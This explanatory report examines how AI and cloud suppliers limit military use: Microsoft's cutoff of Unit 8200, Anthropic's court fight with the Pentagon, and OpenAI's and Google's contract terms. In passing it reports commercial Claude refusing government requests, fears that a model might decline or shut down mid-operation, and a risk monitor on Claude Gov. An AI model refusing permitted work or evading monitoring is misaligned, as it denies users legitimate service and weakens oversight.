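When Microsoft acted against a military customer in September 2025, it knew little about what the customer was doing, even though it ran the computers itself. The customer, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, used Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The magazine published the article on 6 August 2025, after a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call.

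The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though it is impossible to tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its collection to plan air strikes in Gaza. The military also used Azure to transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, so Microsoft was supplying AI as well as storage.

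In May, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms or used its AI to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. But Microsoft admitted that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that the reviews did not cover such use.

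The newspaper allegations were more precise, and Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine them. Microsoft's president told employees that the reviewers went through the company's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the customer's files (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). They found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

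The files were in Microsoft's own data centres, so only a promise to its customers kept it from looking at them. Microsoft presumably also had some of the storage figures in its accounts in May. But a large storage bill looks much the same whether the customer is keeping phone calls or satellite pictures, and Microsoft acted only after outsiders had described what the data was.

Microsoft might have learned of the surveillance sooner from its own staff. According to +972 Magazine, a dedicated team of Microsoft engineers, some of whom had served in Unit 8200, worked with the unit, and one internal document described the contact as daily. An intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to know exactly what the data was but could easily guess, because they had heard that it was audio and that the army had run out of space. Microsoft said it had never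 been aware of the surveillance.

Microsoft's staff in Israel may have known how the ministry was using its systems when headquarters did not. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a *Globes* report that Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough about that use. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026 after the investigation, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. If the suspicion was right, the staff Microsoft placed with the customer had knowledge that never reached the people who could act on it.

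On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, belonging to one unit within the defence ministry. It based the decision on its terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that the use had been legitimate, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft continued to help protect Israel's networks against attack, and The Decoder reports that many agreements, such as Office and Windows licences, stayed in force.

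Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands about seven weeks before Microsoft's announcement, within days of the first article, according to a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. The report puts the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army commented on this, and the army had earlier denied that Microsoft worked with it on storing or processing data.

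According to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), Israeli military officials told the country's press that the unit had backed up the data before losing access and that the army had lost no operational capability. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but nothing published suggests that the surveillance stopped. Microsoft ended its own part in the programme, which matters if a company should answer for what it helps to do. Its withdrawal did much less for the people whose calls the unit had recorded, because another company could supply much the same service.

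Microsoft published its final account in early June 2026, along with five changes to its procedures. It is strengthening its checks before signing national security contracts, and reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. It has also created a channel for employees to report concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how the company develops or deploys its technology. Microsoft did not say it would start reading military customers' files, and evidently expects to learn more from vetting customers and listening to staff.

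### Limits on work that the supplier cannot watch

A supplier largely cannot monitor models on an army's own servers. Microsoft sees nothing in that situation, and Mistral, with fewer staff and less money, is unlikely to see more. A supplier might therefore object that limiting classified work is pointless.

But a contract can still bind a customer that the supplier cannot watch. A ministry that breaks a ban it has signed has to explain why to its own lawyers and auditors, and an officer who objects can cite the contract. Microsoft enforced its terms against Unit 8200 without opening the unit's files, with help from people who talked to reporters. Relying on such people is an unreliable way to catch a breach. The unit had reportedly been storing the calls since 2022, so the programme ran for about three years before Microsoft acted.

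If Mistral discovered a breach, it would also have less power to respond than Microsoft did. It could not disable anything on the ministry's servers, but it could stop the updates, withdraw its engineers, end the agreement or go to court. These measures would cause the ministry some difficulty, though probably not enough to stop a programme that the ministry thought vital to a war.

A supplier can set firmer limits by choosing what to deliver. It can sell a model for handling documents and decline to build one for a drone. It can refuse to fine-tune a model to identify targets, or keep its best model in its own cloud. None of this requires monitoring, because the army never receives what the supplier is worried about.

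Such limits have gaps too, because language models are general tools. A model that summarises supply reports will also summarise reports on possible targets. And if Mistral refused to supply a drone model, an army with good engineers could start from one of the Ministral 3 models Mistral has already published, which can run on a single graphics processor, according to TechRepublic. Losing Mistral's help with fine-tuning might delay that army's project by months, and might stop the project of an army with few engineers.

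Another difficulty, Berger argues, is that security agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if companies often cut them off. France's insistence on its own servers fits that prediction, although the policy is older than Microsoft's decision. A supplier that wants to keep some influence over armies therefore has a reason to avoid controls that could disable a system during an operation.

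Limits agreed before delivery don't carry that risk. An army that knows from the start that a model isn't for autonomous targeting can plan around the gap, and nobody can take the model away during a battle. Mensch's guarantee of "total sovereignty over weapons operation" is therefore a good reason for Mistral to do without an off switch, but a weaker reason to do without limits in the contract or on what it builds. Mistral could propose such limits when the French agreement comes up for renewal, which on a three-year term would be around the end of 2028.

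## What limits did Anthropic set, and how did the Pentagon and the courts respond?

Anthropic set its limits before delivery, and the Pentagon worked within them for about two years before rejecting them. The company allowed most military work but barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 it refused to drop these exclusions. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A California court set aside one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

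### The terms for military customers

Anthropic's general usage policy bars ordinary customers from using Claude to develop weapons or for many kinds of surveillance. The Pentagon got looser terms. By January 2026, it could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in the California case. The terms never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

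Anthropic also gave national security customers their own models, called Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025 through partners' platforms. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The California court found that the limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Mistral is in much the same position when its model runs on a French ministry's server.

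In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the Pentagon and other agencies already used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He also called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. But he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. This exclusion could therefore lapse as the technology improves.

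Amodei objected to mass surveillance partly because he thought the law was out of date. He wrote that US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have met this objection.

The surveillance exclusion protects only Americans. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and his terms might not have stopped an agency from surveilling foreigners as Unit 8200 surveilled Palestinians with Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms are broader on this point because they cover civilians in general.

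The Pentagon describes Anthropic's limits as much wider. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told CNBC in November that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and "battlefield management applications", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a Pentagon-friendly account of the appeals court's ruling, reports that Anthropic had permitted weapons development. Michael may have meant Anthropic's general policy, or terms that it gave up during the talks. The California ruling supports the narrower account, because it found that Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions and insisted on keeping only two.

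### How the talks broke down

The limits caused little trouble at first. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. The California court pointed out that the limits were in force throughout.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "any lawful use" term that would also cover contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic refused to drop its last two exclusions but seems to have been willing to make exceptions. According to Michael, its leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for one.

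Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Still, the offer was unattractive to a commander, who might have to call a supplier during an operation.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. After that, Michael could hardly have accepted Anthropic's exclusions without making an exception to a policy that applied to all suppliers, some of which agreed to the term.

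The Pentagon also grew more suspicious that winter after an Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software vendors about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState, media reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael treated the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere with operations. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or the model's competence, nor does it show that the company tried to stop anything. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude.

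This was a very mild form of the *droit de regard* that Mensch says Mistral does not claim. A supplier that asks about an operation has not vetoed it, but the military may reasonably wonder what the supplier would do if it disliked the answer.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

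Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other implied that Claude was essential to it. A government could in theory distrust the supplier of a product it considers essential, but it would usually look for a replacement, and Hegseth said he had several to choose from.

The Pentagon also denied any interest in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two exclusions would have ruled out little that it wanted to do at the time, and the disagreement was mostly about who may set such a rule. The two sides could also have disagreed about what counts as mass surveillance or human involvement.

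Anthropic refused the ultimatum on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, but that the Pentagon was entitled to choose its contractors and Anthropic would help it move to another supplier. He also accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon rather than private companies. Mensch starts from the same premise but concludes that Mistral should claim no say over how defence customers use its AI. Amodei thought a company could still decline to supply its product for two purposes.

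At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was ordering the supply chain risk designation and that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for this ban.

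The formal determination followed on 3 March and invoked two laws. Its reasoning was based on a four-page memo in which Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. He also complained about Anthropic's terms, its question about the operation and its conduct in the press.

The next day Michael told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "we are very close here". The California court found this hard to reconcile with a memo from two days earlier that had described Anthropic as hostile and the risk as unacceptable. The government also told the court that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said, which weakens the possible explanation that a signed contract would have removed the risk.

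On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, by the beginning of September. Contractors also had to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. In the meantime, the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker.

Other parts of the government went on working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was making available for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. In May Michael called Mythos a separate matter because it could find and patch software vulnerabilities. In November he told CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work.

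### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one against each designation. The laws behind the designations look similar but define a supply chain risk in different words.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest wording | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
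| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes, in effect | No |
| Did the designation punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She held that the first law is about covert acts such as sabotage and malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them at length. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking questions or insisting on contract terms, even if doing so makes the Pentagon doubt its trustworthiness.

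Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth had to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell congressional committees which ones he had considered. He wrote that there were none but discussed no alternatives. The Pentagon could have ended its purchases of Claude in the ordinary way, an obvious alternative that Anthropic had offered to help with. Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that she left it free to choose another supplier.

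In the second case, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ban on using Claude in Pentagon contracts therefore still had a legal basis while Lin's order blocked the first designation.

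In September two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion. They held that training Claude to decline certain tasks amounts to manipulating its design and operation, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously", which appear near "manipulate" in the law, show that Congress meant acts done with bad motives. The majority answered that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, and that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, not why. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", as RedState quotes him.

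The rulings are compatible on this point because Congress wrote two definitions, and Anthropic's conduct can meet one without meeting the other. The appeals court said that the law in the California case does suggest a requirement of hostile intent, and that Lin had reasonably found no such intent.

The majority's account of the danger is harder to fit with the facts in the California case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a war, but Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the model does not change by itself. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government gave up the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's power to train the model, possible updates, and Claude's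 past refusals of government requests.

Each of these grounds has a weakness. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it, and the Pentagon decides when to deploy one. The government's main example of a refusal in the California case came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. However, tests can miss a refusal that only an unusual request would provoke, and an army has more reason than a health agency to worry about that.

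Anthropic's two exclusions were also contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. A supplier probably could not escape the ruling by writing its limits into a contract and leaving them out of training. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing things the Pentagon considered authorised, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Any developer that trains its own models could make such a change, so one that refuses an "any lawful use" term could be labelled a supply chain risk even if it has not trained the model to refuse the uses it excludes.

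The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She relied on the angry posts of 27 February and on Michael's complaint about the company's behaviour "through the press". She also noted that nobody had raised a supply chain risk until newspapers covered the dispute. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" term. It reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from the company and went on negotiating after Amodei published his views.

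The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commerce with Anthropic, both of which are hard to explain as responses to a contract term. The appeals court reviewed a formal exclusion that concerned the Pentagon's own supply chain, which a dispute over terms more plausibly explains.

The majority was also more lenient about alternatives to the designation. It accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of every system that used Claude, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic had objected that the designation branded it a threat to national security, but the judges said that ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have damaged its reputation just as much. They also rejected the argument that the Pentagon should have given Anthropic a hearing first.

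Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes, even a lawful one applied in good faith.

Her reading seems to capture Congress's concern better. If every deliberate change to a product's function counts as manipulation, the specific references to sabotage and malice add little. The majority's reading of the single word is plainer, and "any person" is certainly wider than "an adversary", but that reading would cover a great deal of ordinary software. The National Law Review gives the example of an online service that can cut off a customer for not paying, which could count as a risk of denying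 the government access.

Katsas ended by warning that an AI model with too many constraints might shut down during an operation, and one with too few might invent targets. He wrote that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". His reasoning resembles Mensch's argument from legitimacy. The court decided that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier that sets limits, which does not settle whether a company should set them.

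### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedents and with Lin's ruling.

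Former secretaries of the armed services filed a brief supporting Anthropic before the panel ruled, as did a group of former senior national security officials. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, filed another with the Institute for Security and Technology. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, several trade associations and a group of Catholic scholars also backed the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists one brief for the government at that stage, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

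Thayer's argument is nonetheless serious. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. It is harder for an army to plan around a tool that may decline a task. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. His argument is strongest against unpredictable refusals and weaker against the two exclusions that Anthropic had announced in advance, since the Pentagon could have used another model for those tasks.

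In November, the institute urged the court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, as Foretek reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). In its opposition, filed on 18 November, the government argued that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). This argument is hard to accept, since the ruling decides what "manipulate" means for every technology company that sells to the government.

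Lawyers writing for the website Lawfare have given Anthropic reasons for hope. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December, so the exclusion remains in force.

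### What the limits cost

Anthropic lost its business with the Pentagon, including the agreement worth up to $200 million, though the published accounts do not give the amount it had already received. Within days of Trump's post, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other civilian agencies also stopped using Claude, at least for a time. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. According to the California court, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

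The company feared much larger losses. It told the court that the full set of measures could eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers with Pentagon ties, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made these estimates while asking for relief and assumed that every measure would stand, but Lin's orders blocked many of the measures.

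The dispute also affected other companies. Trade associations told the court that their members had faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and had no clear guidance about products that already contained work done with Claude. The appeals court's ruling left this unclear. Contractors may not use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of" a contract, and the National Law Review asks whether that includes an accounting tool that only indirectly supports the work. Some contractors may avoid the question by removing Claude altogether, including from non-military work.

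Anthropic grew quickly despite the exclusion. In September the appeals court cited reports that the company's valuation had since passed $900 billion. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to Freedom Bunker. The next morning Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

This growth shows that a very large company with many civilian customers could survive the loss of its main military one. The limits may still have cost Anthropic revenue, because it might have grown faster with the Pentagon as a customer. But the lost contracts do not show that the limits were a mistake, since Anthropic set them for reasons that had little to do with revenue.

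Mistral would be less able to withstand such a dispute, because it is far smaller and earns a good part of its revenue from defence. There is no sign that France has threatened to treat a supplier as the Pentagon treated Anthropic. But the most expensive part of Anthropic's dispute came from the government's efforts to stop others from using Claude, and a company that depends heavily on one state has more reason to fear such efforts than the loss of a single contract.

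## What do OpenAI's and Google's Pentagon contracts allow and forbid?

OpenAI and Google have agreed that the Pentagon may use their models for any lawful purpose, the term Anthropic rejected. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, hours after Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Google followed in April. Both agreements contain wording against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's clause on weapons adds little to the Pentagon's own rules, and Google's may not be binding. But OpenAI also kept technical safeguards, which could matter more than anything in its contract.

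### How the two companies gave up their bans

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI then deleted those words but kept a rule against developing or using weapons. Its October 2025 usage policies still bar customers from developing, buying or using weapons, and require OpenAI's approval for national security work. The Pentagon has that approval, so its contract with OpenAI matters more than the general policy.

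In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance technology, after its staff protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone video. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google let its Maven contract expire, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work.

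In February 2025 Google removed that passage, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't name anything it will refuse to build. The December 2024 version of Google's general policy on generative AI doesn't ban military use. It does bar customers from tracking people without their consent, which an intelligence agency could hardly promise not to do.

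In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Under the contracts, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, the companies agreed, besides supplying software, to brief the Pentagon on their models, comment on its AI strategy, take part in simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their future products. This resembles the duty to advise that Mensch described to the French parliament.

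Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. The same objection applies to Mistral. Although a supplier usually knows best how its model fails, it also wants to sell the customer its next model.

### What OpenAI's contract says about weapons

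The 2026 deals extended this work to classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the company signed, sets out three "red lines" and prints extracts from the contract. The limits on weapons and automated decisions in these extracts are narrower than the red lines.

| OpenAI's red line | What the published clauses forbid |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
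| No directing of autonomous weapons | Directing them "independently" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules |

The contract begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", as long as each use complies with "applicable law", meets operational requirements and follows established protocols for safety and oversight. The military sets its own operational requirements, so that condition is unlikely to restrain it. The protocols might, but it's unclear from the extract whose they are or what they require.

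The clause on weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", a condition the red line does not have. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid using an OpenAI model to direct it.

The word "independently" narrows the clause further. If a model picks targets and an officer approves each one after looking at it for a few seconds, the model is arguably not directing the weapon independently, even though the officer contributes very little. OpenAI could reply that its filters would catch such a system, but that would be a technical limit, not a contractual one.

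The third red line has the same weakness. OpenAI says it won't support systems such as "social credit", which score citizens on their behaviour, but the clause forbids automated decisions only if existing rules already require a human to approve them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described his principle on weapons as "human responsibility for the use of force". The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* points out that an army can assign responsibility after an attack, whereas Anthropic had asked for human oversight. Altman's phrase therefore fits the contract better than OpenAI's published red line.

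### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find, track and rank potential targets.

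The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test each weapon under realistic conditions, train its operators and review its legality. The weapon must stay within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request further instructions from the operator.

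Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, before formal development and again before entering service. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is one of the officials who must approve development, as under secretary for research and engineering.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain defensive systems that operate under supervision, such as one that shoots down missiles heading for a crewed ship. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for "urgent military need". The directive does not cover autonomous cyber weapons at all.

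None of this bans autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the previous version of the directive did not require a "human in the loop" either. The 2023 version kept the central sentence about human judgement, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for again failing to define "appropriate levels". No US law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth in July.

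OpenAI's clause therefore applies only where human control is required, and such a requirement is hard to find for most conventional weapons. The clause would probably apply if a commander used a model to choose targets for a weapon that the Pentagon had approved only as semi-autonomous. It seems to forbid very little once the right officials have approved a weapon as autonomous. On this reading, the Pentagon has promised OpenAI that it will follow its own approval procedure.

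OpenAI's red line and the contract clause apparently treat the ship's missile defence differently. The system is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, so the red line would bar OpenAI's models from it. But the directive lets the system fire without a human decision on each target, so the clause would apparently allow an OpenAI model to direct it, even though a language model would be a poor choice for a job that mostly requires speed.

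### Does the contract fix today's rules?

OpenAI claims that later changes to the rules cannot loosen its limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. If the Pentagon relaxed its testing rules, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 standard still applied to its models.

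The sentence about human control has no date. It refers to cases where policy "requires" human control, which most naturally means policy at the time of use. "Applicable law" ordinarily means the law at that time too. The surveillance clauses cite statutes such as the National Security Act of 1947, but the year is part of the statute's name and doesn't tie the contract to the law as it stood in 1947.

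OpenAI might still persuade a court that the contract locks in the 2023 version of the directive. The sentence citing that version directly follows the one on human control, so a judge could decide that both refer to it. An unpublished part of the contract might also lock in the rules. But winning this argument would gain OpenAI little on autonomous weapons, since the 2023 directive lets the Pentagon approve them.

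On 5 June Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The memorandum also provides for a yearly review, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), so the policy behind OpenAI's clause could keep changing during the contract.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would manage the risks if the revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for a modest update to the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A clearer definition would also help OpenAI, whose contract uses the term.

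In April the military had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets to anticipate more autonomy, according to a Bloomberg report carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a current practice in which humans initiate actions, and future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that fast wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

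The official described present practice, while the doctrine is partly about the future, so both may be accurate. OpenAI's clause depends on what the Pentagon requires, so if the Pentagon came to accept monitoring in place of a human decision, the clause would probably permit that too.

### What OpenAI's contract says about surveillance

OpenAI obtained stronger language on surveillance only after a public backlash. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing law. This wording was weak because almost any programme has some constraints. The contract also mentioned only "private information", which did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Amodei had specifically objected to this practice.

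The Decoder reported that OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal and that some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts and switched to Claude, which became the most popular app in Apple's store. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". On 2 March, OpenAI announced two new clauses. One states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. The other clarifies that this bans deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

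These clauses are stricter than OpenAI's red line in one respect. The red line is only about mass surveillance, but the clauses, read literally, also protect a single American from deliberate monitoring. They also go beyond existing law, because agencies may lawfully buy much of this data. The explicit mention of purchased data would have almost no purpose if, as a sceptic could argue, the opening words "consistent with applicable laws" meant that the clause permits any surveillance the law allows.

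The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a more serious weakness. An agency that intercepts foreigners' calls will also collect what Americans say to them. If it then used a model to search all the calls, it could say it was monitoring foreigners and had picked up the Americans incidentally. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its AI contracts allow this kind of surveillance.

OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. This excludes some of the most likely users for now. But if the agencies signed a new agreement, the surveillance clauses would not protect foreigners, because they cover only Americans, as did the exclusion Anthropic wanted.

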